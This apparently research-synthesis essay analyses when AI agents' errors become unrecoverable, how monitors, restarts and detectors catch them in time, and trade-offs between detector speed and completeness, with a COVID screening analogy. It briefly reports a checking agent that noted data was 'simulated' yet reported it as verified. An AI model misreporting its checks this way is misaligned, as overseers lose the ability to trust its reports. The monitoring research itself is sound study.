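In the second row, 520 of 721 errors remain after two steps, so an average share of 0.85 (the square root of 520/721) remains after each step. In the third row, 239 of 520 remain after eight steps, for an average of 0.91 per step (the eighth root of 239/520).

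Because the reported median window is one step, at least 593 of the 1,184 errors must have locked in by the end of step 1. The hazard is therefore at least 18 percent at step 1 and at most 12 percent at step 2. If it were 15 percent at both steps, about 612 errors, more than half, would still be recoverable after step 1, and the median would be two steps. So the hazard falls quickly at first and then more slowly, although part of the fall probably comes from pooling quick and slow kinds of error.

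The 39 percent estimate is less precise than one would expect from 1,184 runs, because the failures come from only 89 tasks. If we again assume a correlation of 0.3 between errors from the same task, the data would be equivalent to about 250 independent errors, and the true share could be anywhere from 33 to 45 percent.

The table also omits repaired errors. Counting just one for each of the roughly 430 successful runs that recovered from an error would lower the share of errors that leave no time from 39 to about 29 percent, and counting the repaired errors in failed runs would lower it further.

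### A monitor that reads unfinished runs

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor to judge whether an unfinished run had already passed lock-in. They tested it on 2,659 partial runs, made by cutting off 300 failed and 300 successful runs at various points, and did not tell it how the runs had ended.

The detector's alarms were right 82 percent of the time, but it flagged only 3.7 to 8.7 percent of failures before lock-in. Its recall, the share of cases it should have flagged and did, was 28.8 percent at best.

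Recall and effective coverage differ here because the monitor had to recognise runs that were already lost. A monitor that did this perfectly would have an effective coverage of zero. An alarm one step after the decisive error, while the agent could still recover, would count as a false alarm and lower its precision. The 28.8 percent therefore does not measure the share of errors this monitor could catch in time to repair. The 3.7 to 8.7 percent is closer, but it is still an upper limit, because someone has to act on the alarm and the repair has to work.

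The monitor's median lead over lock-in was zero steps, which may be a slight underestimate. There were only four or five cuts per run, and a monitor that read every step might have raised some alarms between cuts.

The monitor's recall was 18.2 percent when it had only the task's name and 28.8 percent when it also had the main requirements. The gain depended on the kind of error. Recall rose from 3 to 22 percent for ignored requirements and from 15 to 32 percent for false premises, where the agent acts on an assumption it has not checked. False premises caused 31 percent of all the decisive errors, more than any other kind. Recall rose only from 38 to 42 percent for problems with the environment, such as something outside the agent's control that blocks the work, because those problems show in the agent's behaviour even without the requirements.

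The monitor flagged only 2 to 3 percent of early partial runs that went on to succeed, so it was not just guessing that difficult-looking tasks would fail. Showing the monitor the requirements raises p in the coverage formula, because a monitor can't find a broken rule it has never seen, however much time it has.

### Restarting the agent from every stage of a failure

Annotators who mark lock-in see only one continuation of each run, the one that failed. If an agent still had a 30 percent chance of recovering at some step, it would fail seven times in ten, and the record of each failure would look much like that of a run with no chance of recovery. Annotators will therefore tend to place lock-in too early.

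Shen and colleagues avoided this by restarting the agent partway through its failed runs. They sampled 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. An agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B attempted each task eight times, with a limit of 100 steps. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. Such tasks reveal little, because the agent either had no chance of success to lose or would usually recover from an error. Shen and colleagues therefore studied only the 21 tasks with two to six successes.

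For each failed run, the researchers re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container and checked that the output was the same. About a quarter of the runs did not reproduce, mostly because a command printed a random value, and were dropped. For the remaining 47, the researchers saved a copy of the container every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that.

The agent then continued eight times from each saved copy, limited to the steps it had left at that point. The share of these continuations that succeeded estimates its chance of success from there. When that chance fell by a quarter or more between two copies, further continuations from the steps in between narrowed down where the drop happened. Analyzing each failed run took 331 continuations on average.

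The point of no return is the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15 percent, with one-sided 95 percent confidence at each point tested. If 24 continuations from a step all fail, the upper confidence limit is 10 percent and the step qualifies. If one succeeds, the limit rises to 19 percent and the step does not qualify. A run past the point of no return may still have a small chance of success.

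Shen and colleagues list the largest drop and the point of no return for each of the 47 failures. Counting the steps between the two points gives a second set of windows to compare with the annotated ones.

| Time left for recovery | *Failure as a Process*, 1,184 failures | Shen and colleagues, 47 failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 step | 61% | 68% |
| At least 3 steps | 44% | 62% |
| More than 10 steps | 20% | 43% |

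The windows are longer in the second column, especially the long ones. This could be because annotators place lock-in too early, but the two studies also used different tasks, and the runs in the second column are much longer, with a median of 75 steps. The sample is also small and comes from only 21 tasks. Still, in both studies about a third of failures leave no time, and a sizeable group leaves a long time. In the second column, the failures without a window include four in which the agent's chance was already below the threshold before its largest drop.

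### Sudden and gradual losses

In the 17 runs where most of the chance disappeared at one step, the point of no return came a median of 2 steps after the largest drop. In the 30 runs where the chance fell gradually, the median was 13 steps.

In one case, the chance of recovery fell suddenly while the agent was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 from step 6 did. The action at step 6 was a harmless search for files, but the agent had just blamed the wrong part of the code. In another case, from the mathematics library SymPy, the chance fell gradually. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded, and the chance then fell over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a mistaken explanation.

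A single damage time describes the first run well but the second poorly, because an alarm at step 15 of the second run would come too late to preserve the original chance of success but early enough to save part of it. Gradual failure is probably common. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 percent of the failed runs they studied. Some of their terminal runs come from the same public data as those in *Failure as a Process*, so the two studies are not fully independent. *Failure as a Process* assigns a decisive error to every failed run, and in gradual failures that choice must have been partly arbitrary.

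A shortage of steps can also cause part of a gradual loss. Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage of the measurement for ten runs, giving each continuation the full 100 steps. The largest drop moved later in four runs and earlier in none. An agent that fails late may therefore have had a workable plan but too few steps left to carry it out.

In 35 of the 47 failures, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In most of the steps where the drop occurred, the agent only read something. A checker that inspects only edits would therefore start after the largest drop in most of these runs.

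### Labels that miss the loss

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to read the failed runs and identify the first mistake, using instructions that Rahman and colleagues had written for this task. Of the models' 162 labels, 67 fell before the largest drop, 7 at it, and 88 after it. Of those 88, 43 came after the point of no return, when a warning could hardly have helped.

An early label may not be a useful warning. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the labelled steps by running at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each one. At 64 of them, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A model can label a step that looks like a mistake but did no harm, or a step where a wrong idea became visible in the code long after the agent had adopted it.

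A human annotator did not do much better on 30 of the failures. Of 23 labels, 2 fell at the largest drop and 10 after the point of no return. This person did not know how the runs had ended and looked for the first mistake, whereas the annotators of *Failure as a Process* knew that a run had failed and looked for the decisive one, so the result doesn't show that their labels are wrong. But even when two readers agree closely on a step, the agent may have lost the task at a different one, and only restarts can show where it did.

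### What a restart gains

A controller that detects trouble can restart the task with the steps that remain. This helps if a fresh start is more likely to succeed than continuing. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the earliest step at which a fresh start's chance of success is higher by at least 10 percentage points.

By their calculation, restarting there would raise the expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Waiting until the point of no return would raise it only to 0.53, because fewer steps would remain for the new attempt. Both figures assume the controller never restarts a run that was going to succeed. Restarting wherever a judge saw a first mistake would lower success by 0.03 to 0.08. The two newest judges found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, and restarting those runs puts their success at risk.

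They then ran 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 failures that had a restart point. The restarts succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 45 percent and an estimated 26 percent for continuing without a restart.

The whole gain from restarting came from runs in which the agent had already done something worth undoing. In 13 of the 30 failures, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, so any apparent advantage comes from chance variation in the estimates. Fresh attempts there succeeded 26 percent of the time, against an estimated 27 percent for continuing. In the other 17 failures, fresh attempts succeeded 49 percent of the time, against 25 percent for continuing. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, the calculated gain was only 0.05, because a fresh start seldom succeeded either.

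A short formula shows why the gain can vary so much. Let s be the share of runs that would succeed if left alone, and R the chance that a restart succeeds. Suppose a monitor stops a share u of the runs that would fail and a share v of the runs that would succeed. The change in the success rate is then

(1 − s) × u × R − s × v × (1 − R).

With s = 0.5, u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, the monitor is right 90 percent of the time. The monitor lowers the success rate by 5 points if restarts never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80 percent of the time. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) gives the same range for a monitor with 90 percent accuracy.

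One study of 194 runs of a coding agent on 19 SymPy bug reports gives reason for caution about restarts. Restarting one model after 16 calls seemed to raise its success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the gain came from a single failed attempt on one task and did not recur on new tasks. For a second model, restarts lowered the rate by 42 percentage points. The study then compared restarting with continuing in 103 situations and found no statistically significant difference in any of them.

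These results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, who also calculated a loss of 0.07 for restarting every run at step 10. A restart after a fixed number of calls does not depend on how the run is going. The gain that Shen and colleagues found depends on knowing each run's remaining chance of success, which took hundreds of continuations per run to measure. A working controller would have to estimate that chance from the record alone, and the judges' labels were a poor substitute for measuring it.

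### What this allows one to conclude for agents of late 2026

The models in *Failure as a Process* date from 2025, and the 21 combinations of model and scaffold passed between 19 and 45 percent of their tasks. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), dated 1 October, Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 88 percent with Terminus 2, one of the same three scaffolds. The task sets differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a late-2026 agent would not make most of the errors in the 2025 data.

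Newer versions of Terminal-Bench have harder tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each pass about 34 percent of tasks on version 3.0, and its plot of those runs has an axis that extends to 1,250 steps. The median failed run in *Failure as a Process* had 27 steps. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed the tasks that had become too easy and adjusted the time limits. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* is 67 percent.

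The 39 percent that leave no time and the median window of one step should therefore not be used to plan for a current agent, whose windows could be longer or shorter. A stronger agent repairs more of its errors unaided, which lengthens the windows, but the errors that still cause failures may be the ones it cannot detect. Runs of several hundred steps also allow longer windows, and they let an error spread further before anyone checks.

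The shape of the curve, with many errors that leave no time and a long tail of errors that leave plenty, is more likely to carry over. It appeared in two studies that used different tasks, models and definitions of damage. But neither study tested a leading model of late 2026 as the agent, and both used coding tasks in containers.

A team could repeat the restart measurement on its own agent. Locating only the point of no return would take roughly 170 continuations per failed run, judging by how Shen and colleagues allocated theirs. Finding suitable failures may be harder. Their agent solved 68 percent of tasks overall, and only 21 of the 150 tasks had a pass rate between 25 and 75 percent. An agent that solves nearly nine tasks in ten will probably have even fewer in that range, so a team with such an agent would need harder tasks.

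## Whether noticing an error leads to its repair

So far, a flag that comes before the damage has counted as a repair, sometimes after a delay. But an agent can receive the flag and do nothing, or respond in a way that leaves the error in place, such as rerunning the refund calculation from the uncorrected spreadsheet. Coverage therefore needs another factor, w, the share of timely flags that end in a working correction:

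c = w × pδ / (δ + η).

With a p of 0.9, a mean detection time of 4 steps and a mean damage time of 10, coverage was 0.64. If only half of the timely flags lead to a repair, coverage drops to 0.32. The formula also leaves out the many errors that agents repair without help.

### Errors that agents repair themselves

*When to Intervene?* follows 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used desktop programs and websites. Two language models drafted the annotations independently, and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 725 of the errors (52 percent) on their own. In 172 of those repairs, about a quarter, the record shows no moment at which the agent recognised the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then pick the right product without mentioning the loop. A log that counts only acknowledged errors would miss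 these repairs.

In one run, the agent was searching for a flight and clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then typed "SEA" there at step 4. It noticed the error at step 5, two steps after making it, and took three more steps to repair it by reopening the airline's page.

Among repaired errors, the median time from onset to repair was two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks. Where the record shows recognition, agents usually recognised the error about one step after onset. Repair was slower and less predictable. Agents finished 73 percent of desktop repairs within two steps of recognising the error, but the longest desktop repair took 78 steps from onset, and the longest web repair took 48.

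These times cover only the errors that agents repaired. Agents repaired 55 percent of desktop errors, about half of them within two steps of onset, so they had repaired only about 27 percent of all desktop errors by then. The data are also not enough to calculate w, because the study does not report how many errors agents recognised but failed to repair.

Faster detection helps less when repair is the slower stage. Suppose that noticing an error takes one step on average, repairing it takes three more, and the hazard of damage is 0.1 per step throughout. With constant hazards, the agent notices the error before damage occurs with probability 0.91 and then repairs it in time with probability 0.77, so it repairs 70 percent of errors in time. Halving the time to notice raises this to 73 percent, and halving the repair time raises it to 79 percent. A checker that only flags an error shortens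 the first stage, while one that also identifies the wrong cell may shorten both.

Repairing only some of a run's errors may not help much. Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they repaired every annotated error, 18 percent of those in which they repaired some, and 21 percent of those in which they repaired none. Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap, since errors in easier tasks are easier to repair.

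### Noticing without repairing

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether noticing an error leads to its repair in *CUA-Recovery*, also titled *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They put six computer-use agents back into their own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the error, without warning them about it. Each agent could take up to 100 more steps. Agents completed the task in 15.6 percent of runs when they recognised the inherited error and in 12.2 percent when they did not. Agents that saw a problem often left the wrong data unchanged, or corrected it in one place and missed its other consequences.

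The 15.6 percent is not an estimate of w, because an agent could repair the inherited error and then fail for a different reason, and because the same agent had already failed once to repair each of these errors. The small difference between the two groups is more informative, but noticing may not have caused all of it, since errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to repair.

Noticing can also increase while repair declines. Between 20 and 25 steps after the error, the share of errors that GPT 5.5 recognised rose from 16 to 21 percent, while the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts fell from 25.5 to 18.9 percent. The agent's context held only the last 20 screenshots. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error's effects become more visible as they spread, but that by then the screenshot of the original mistake has dropped out of context, so the agent has to work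 out where the problem began. The evidence is thin because few runs lasted 25 steps beyond the error. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern, but its completion rate of 7.7 percent at 20 steps could reflect just one success in 13.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 recorded recoveries, which improved its ability to notice errors more than its ability to repair them fully. The share of errors it recognised rose from 20 to 35 percent. When it took over right after the error, the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percent. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it completed none, with or without the training.

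Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 68 of them (72 percent), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs and left it unused in 60 (88 percent). In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in some agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

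An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs (31 percent). There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or a retry. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

That zero is close to guaranteed, because Wang and colleagues recorded only errors whose consequences carried through to the failure. In 11 runs, they placed the onset later than the step that human annotators had called decisive, usually because the agents had repaired the earlier error. The study therefore shows how responses fail, but not how often they do. Wang and colleagues also report no check of the language model's labels for evidence, flags and responses against human labels.

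### Which errors the studies count

For *TRAJDEBUG*, a study of how to debug failed runs, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark every local error in 50 runs, 20 of them from the same Who&When collection. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run, Qi and colleagues counted 205 of the remaining 331 (62 percent) as repaired by the agent. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 were never repaired but did no harm (for example, a miscount that no later step used).

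| Errors counted | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|
| 1,202 errors in desktop tasks, from successful and failed runs | 55% |
| 201 errors in web tasks, from successful and failed runs | 33% |
| 331 non-critical errors in 50 failed runs | 62% |
| All 381 errors in the same 50 runs, critical ones included | 54% |
| 95 errors that led to a run's failure | 0% |

The last three rows differ mostly because they cover different errors. The 62 percent excludes the errors that decided the failures, while the zero covers only those errors. The 62 percent is also uncertain because the annotators' agreement on what became of each error was only fair (kappa 0.38). Qi and colleagues say they kept an outcome only if all three annotators agreed, yet the counts for the three outcomes add up to all 331 errors, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement.

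*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports very different results from tests of nine models on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run, and the agent rarely recovered. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. In a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but with 16 links the best model succeeded in a third of its attempts.

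Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast. In one task, the agent keeps running totals of several accounts. If it adds 100 and 30 and gets 120, every later total in that account is 10 too low, even if the later arithmetic is right. The agent gets no feedback about the slip, and scoring each step counts the one error many times. An agent that mistakenly types a city into the address bar, however, can see on the next screen that the departure field is still empty. The models also differed, and Mittal's included some with as few as 1.2 billion parameters and older commercial models such as GPT-4o mini.

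Mittal gives no count of repairs, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper projects a 42 percent success rate for eight-step tasks from a per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 0.02. The claim that errors persist is plausible for tasks without feedback, but it should not be extended to agents that can see the results of their actions. Feedback does not guarantee repair, however, as the unused evidence in the multi-agent runs shows.

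Long runs also make it harder to find the error that matters. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to name the critical step in finished, failed runs. The models named the exact step 29 to 47 percent of the time in runs averaging 9 steps, and 7 to 17 percent of the time in coding runs averaging 120 steps. Some of this drop is expected, because a random guess is right about 11 percent of the time with 9 steps and less than 1 percent with 120. But someone acting on a diagnosis still needs the right step. Qi and colleagues' own method, which searches in stages, found the critical step in only 24 percent of the long coding runs.

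Even so, a diagnosis can help with a new attempt. Qi and colleagues reran the tasks an agent had failed, adding advice based on their method's diagnosis to its instructions, and the agent's overall success rate rose from 78 to 89 percent. With advice from a general reflection on the failed run instead, the rate rose to 85 percent. They did not test a second attempt without advice, so some of both gains may come from trying again.

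### Self-repair as a third event

Self-repair belongs in the model as a third competing event, alongside detection and damage. Let ρ be its hazard, the chance that the agent completes its own repair in the next moment. If all three hazards are constant, each event comes first in proportion to its hazard. For now, let p and w be 1, so that the detector can find every error and every flag leads at once to a repair. The repaired share is then

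(δ + ρ) / (δ + ρ + η).

Suppose all three hazards are 0.2. Without the detector, the agent repairs 0.2/0.4, or half, of its errors. With the detector, the repaired share is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The detector therefore raises the repaired share by about 0.17.

A team could easily report a larger number. The detector comes first for a third of all errors, so the log credits it with 0.33. But the agent would have repaired half of those errors anyway. A calculation that ignores self-repair gives 0.2/0.4, or 0.50, for the same detector. The actual contribution is

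δ/(δ + ρ + η) × η/(ρ + η),

which is the share of errors that the detector reaches first, multiplied by the chance that such an error would otherwise have done damage. If the detector can find only a share p of errors, the contribution shrinks by that factor.

| Self-repair hazard ρ (δ = η = 0.2) | Repaired without the detector | Repaired with it | Detector comes first | Detector's contribution |
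|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

A detector helps less on an agent that repairs more of its own errors. On desktop tasks in *When to Intervene?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66 percent, so a detector's measured benefit on one model may not hold for its successor.

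A value of 0.2 for ρ is plausible. If the hazards were constant, a median repair time of two steps would imply a total hazard of about 0.35 per step. Since agents repaired 55 percent of the desktop errors, self-repair would account for about 0.19 of that. But the fit is crude, because with a total hazard of 0.35 essentially no error would stay open for 78 steps. The real errors must be a mixture of ones that agents repair quickly and ones they repair slowly or never.

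A detector's contribution can depend heavily on whether it finds errors that the agent would not repair on its own. Suppose the agent on its own repairs half of its errors immediately and never repairs the rest. If the detector finds the other errors with a hazard of 0.2, and the damage hazard is also 0.2, it saves half of them and adds 0.25 to the repaired share. If it finds only the errors that the agent repairs anyway, it adds nothing. A detector built on the same model as the agent might add almost nothing, because it may overlook the same errors. A team can measure the contribution by switching the detector off in a random half of its test runs and comparing the repaired shares.

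### Interrupting a repair under way

An intervention can also do harm by stopping a repair that would have worked. Suppose that each flag replaces the agent's own attempt with an outside correction, which works with probability w. The detector's contribution becomes

δ/(δ + ρ + η) × (w − ρ/(ρ + η)).

Detection lowers the share of errors repaired if the correction it triggers works less often than the agent would have succeeded alone. With all three hazards at 0.2 and a correction success probability w of 0.4, the repaired share falls from 0.50 to 0.47. In this case a faster detector lowers the share further, because it interrupts more of the agent's own repairs.

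Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured similar harm in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small critic model to predict whether a run would fail. It scored 0.94 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. When the critic expected failure, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning. On a set of questions that need several steps of research, one agent's success rate fell from 64 percent to at most 38.5 percent, while another's did not change under the mildest form of intervention. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded straight away.

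The comparison covers the same tasks with and without the critic. If the critic interrupts an agent that would have repaired its own error, and the run then fails, that failure counts as harm from the critic. But most of the harm may have come from runs with no error to repair, and the comparison can't separate these from the interrupted repairs.

If a critic rescues a share a of the runs that would fail and breaks a share b of the runs that would succeed, it helps only if the failure rate is above the break-even point, b/(a + b). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, a was about 0.12 and b about 0.56, so the break-even point was 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of those tasks on its own, and the critic raised success slightly, by 2.8 points in the best variant of the full test.

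When hazards are constant, waiting a few steps before intervening is never the best choice. An error that has stayed open for three steps has the same chance of self-repair as a new one, so if intervening is worthwhile at all, it is best done immediately. Waiting makes sense only if the agent is more likely to repair some errors than others. Suppose the agent repairs half of its errors with a hazard of 0.6 per step and never repairs the other half, and an outside correction works 70 percent of the time on either kind.

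| Steps waited before intervening | Repaired, damage hazard 0.05 | Repaired, damage hazard 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Never intervene | 0.46 | 0.33 |

When damage is slow, the agent can repair most of the errors it is able to repair within two steps, and most of the rest need help, but when damage is fast, more errors do their damage during each step of waiting than are repaired because of it.

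A better policy would treat errors the agent will repair differently from those it won't from the start, if it could tell them apart. *When to Intervene?* tests a method that predicts from the last five steps whether the agent will repair an error. Depending on the model that ran the agent, the method identified 59 to 75 percent of the errors that stayed unrepaired, and about 70 percent of the errors it predicted would stay unrepaired did so. The researchers gave the method the step at which the error occurred, which a monitor in a live run would have to find for itself, and they did not carry out any interventions.

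A safeguard can also slow the damage without interrupting the agent. In the refund run, a rule that held outgoing emails for a few steps would have given the agent time to reread the invoice and correct the cell. If the agent had not done so by the end of the hold, a checker or a person could have stepped in before the customer received the promise.

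## Choosing between faster and more complete detection

Suppose a team can use only one of two detectors. Detector A finds 99 percent of errors with a mean delay of 10 steps, perhaps because it occasionally rereads the whole trajectory. Detector B briefly checks every action and finds 70 percent of errors with a mean delay of 1 step. If both hazards are constant, the share of errors that each detector catches in time is c = pδ/(δ + η).

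| Mean damage time | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 21 steps | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.98 | 0.70 |

To find the break-even point, let T be the mean damage time and d a detector's mean delay. The formula becomes c = pT/(T + d), and the two detectors tie when

T = (p_B × d_A − p_A × d_B) / (p_A − p_B) = (0.70 × 10 − 0.99 × 1) / 0.29 ≈ 21 steps.

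If the numerator of this fraction is zero or negative, A is better however fast the damage comes. So B can be better only if it is faster by a larger factor than A is more complete. B easily meets this condition, since it is ten times as fast and A is only 1.4 times as complete. The break-even point depends heavily on how much B misses. It would be 8 steps if B found half of all errors, and 89 steps if it found 90 percent.

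The break-even point also depends on the shape of the damage hazard. If every error did damage after the same number of steps, B would be better only when that number was 12 or less. With a falling hazard (Weibull shape 0.5), B is better up to a mean time to damage of about 50 steps, because many errors do damage long before the mean. Errors that do immediate damage reduce both detectors' coverage by the same factor, so the team should leave them out when it estimates T.

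The arithmetic favors B for fast damage, but choosing B on that basis also depends on four claims about the agent and its surroundings:

- Errors usually do damage before A would flag them.
- The errors that B misses are no more harmful than the ones it finds.
- A correction follows soon after the flag.
- B's false alarms cost less than the damage it prevents.

### Speed has more room, but a smaller effect per percent

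A 1 percent increase in completeness helps more than a 1 percent increase in speed, although the first row of the table may suggest that speed matters more. Let s = δ/(δ + η) be the share of findable errors that the detector flags in time, so that c = p × s. Raising p by 1 percent raises c by 1 percent. Raising δ by 1 percent raises c by only about (1 − s) percent, because the faster detector also reaches some errors that it would have caught in time anyway. With a mean damage time of 5 steps, that is 0.67 percent for A and 0.17 percent for B.

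Improving speed can still raise c more than improving completeness, because speed often has more room to improve. Neither p nor s can exceed 1, so perfect completeness would multiply c by 1/p, and instant detection would multiply it by 1/s, which equals 1 + η/δ.

| Detector and mean damage time | Most that speed can multiply c by | Most that completeness can multiply c by |
|---|---|---|
| A, 5 steps | 3.0 | 1.01 |
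| B, 5 steps | 1.2 | 1.43 |
| A, 100 steps | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| B, 100 steps | 1.01 | 1.43 |

A team that has A should make it faster in both cases, while a team that has B should extend it to detect more kinds of error, even when damage is fast. In general, whichever of p and s is smaller has more room for improvement. The effort required also matters. Doubling a detector's speed may only require running it twice as often, whereas raising p usually requires a new kind of check.

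### How soon coding errors do damage

The recovery windows in *Failure as a Process* and the longer ones Shen and colleagues measured with restarts allow the same comparison without assuming constant hazard rates. The comparison counts the errors each detector finds while they are still recoverable.

| Detector | Saved in *Failure as a Process* | Saved in Shen and colleagues' 47 runs |
|---|---|---|
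| Finds every error, 11 steps after onset | 20% | 43% |
| Finds half of errors, 1 step after onset | 30% | 34% |
| Finds 70% of errors, 1 step after onset | 43% | 48% |

On the first set of runs, the quick detector needs to find only a third of errors to match the perfect slow one. On the second, it needs to find 63 percent, so a quick detector that finds half of them does worse than the slow one. The second set is too small to be conclusive, but it shows that the case for speed depends on which set's windows one trusts.

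All these figures are based on the assumption that an immediate correction always works before the deadline and never works after it. This understates the slow detector's value if outside help can still rescue a run after the deadline. Neither study tested a detector that finds half of errors within a step, and the monitor in *Failure as a Process* fell far short of that.

### Which errors the quick detector misses

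A detector that looks briefly at each action will tend to find obvious errors, such as a failed command. The agent notices and repairs many of these itself, so B may perform best on the errors the team least needs it to catch.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 errors can never do damage and the other 70 have a mean damage time of 5 steps. Detector A prevents damage from 23 of the 70. Detector B prevents damage from 58 if it misses only harmless errors, and from 33 if its 30 misses are all harmful, which is still more than A. But if half of all errors are harmless and B's misses are all harmful, B prevents damage from 17 errors and A from 16 or 17, so B's advantage disappears. Comparing the detectors only on errors that would have done damage avoids this problem.

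### A parallel from virus screening

Public health officials faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic, between a sensitive laboratory test and a less sensitive test that people could take more often. In this comparison, infection corresponds to the agent's error, transmission to the damage, and isolation to the correction. The scoping review *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19* cites a 2021 modelling study by Larremore and colleagues, which concluded that effective screening depends mostly on how often people take the test and how soon they get the result, and only secondarily on the test's sensitivity.

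*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* presents another model, of a campus with 5,000 students over an 80-day semester. In this model, each infected student would infect 2.5 others on average without screening, and ten infections arrive from outside each week.

| Time between tests | Infections, 70% sensitive test | Infections, 90% sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
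| 1 day | 162 | 149 |
| 2 days | 243 | |
| 3 days | 379 | |
| 7 days | 1,840 | 1,118 |

Weekly screening with the more sensitive test leads to about seven times as many infections as daily screening with the less sensitive one. Sensitivity matters more when screening is less frequent. Raising it cuts infections by 39 percent when screening is weekly and by 8 percent when it is daily.

Daily screening needs seven times as many tests as weekly screening, so the choice between them can depend on the price of a test. *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency* assumes that a laboratory test costs 50 dollars and a rapid test costs 5. At those prices, a daily budget that covers rapid tests for the whole population would cover laboratory tests for only a tenth of it.

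The parallel is limited because a later test can catch an infection that an earlier one missed. If misses are independent, a 70 percent test finds 97 percent of infections within three tries. B misses the same 30 percent of errors however often it checks, because it can't recognise them. These models therefore support running an imperfect check more often, which raises δ, but not accepting a lower p.

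These studies are also models. *Rapid Antigen Test LumiraDxTM vs. Real Time Polymerase Chain Reaction*, a 2022 evaluation of one rapid test, noted that solid evidence for the effectiveness of mass antigen screening was still lacking. Even in a model, frequent testing can leave a lot of risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* estimates a 42 percent chance that a laboratory worker's infection grows into an outbreak of 50 or more. Testing five times a week, with 80 percent peak sensitivity and isolation a day after a positive result, lowers that estimate to 12 percent.

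### When the response is slow

With a constant damage hazard η, a response delay of r steps multiplies both detectors' coverage by e^(−ηr), so B still beats A, but by a much smaller margin. With a mean damage time of 5 steps and a response delay of 10, A catches 4 errors in 100 and B catches 8, compared with 33 and 58 when corrections are immediate. A team in this position should shorten its response delay first.

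False alarms can slow the response further. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* modelled this with turnaround times from a laboratory in Cambridge, England. Once requests exceeded the laboratory's capacity, a backlog delayed results, so keeping demand slightly below capacity prevented more infections than exceeding it. A person who reviews an agent's alerts has the same problem. Suppose the reviewer can clear 12 alerts an hour on average, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. At 6 alerts an hour, an alert takes 10 minutes on average from arrival to resolution, including the wait. At 11 an hour, it takes an hour on average, whether the alarm is true or false.

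### What an earlier alarm costs

A detector can usually raise alarms earlier by requiring less evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. The theory of quickest change detection quantifies this tradeoff for a stream of observations whose statistical pattern changes at an unknown time. The aim is to detect the change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms.

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control. At every step, the detector calculates how many times more likely the latest observation would be after a change than before it, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

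Before a change the total tends to drift down. Afterwards it rises by D per step on average, where D is the information that each observation carries about the change, in units called nats. The mean delay is therefore about b/D. Chance runs of misleading evidence become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, so the mean time between false alarms, γ, is at least e^b. Setting b = ln γ gives

mean delay ≈ ln γ / D.

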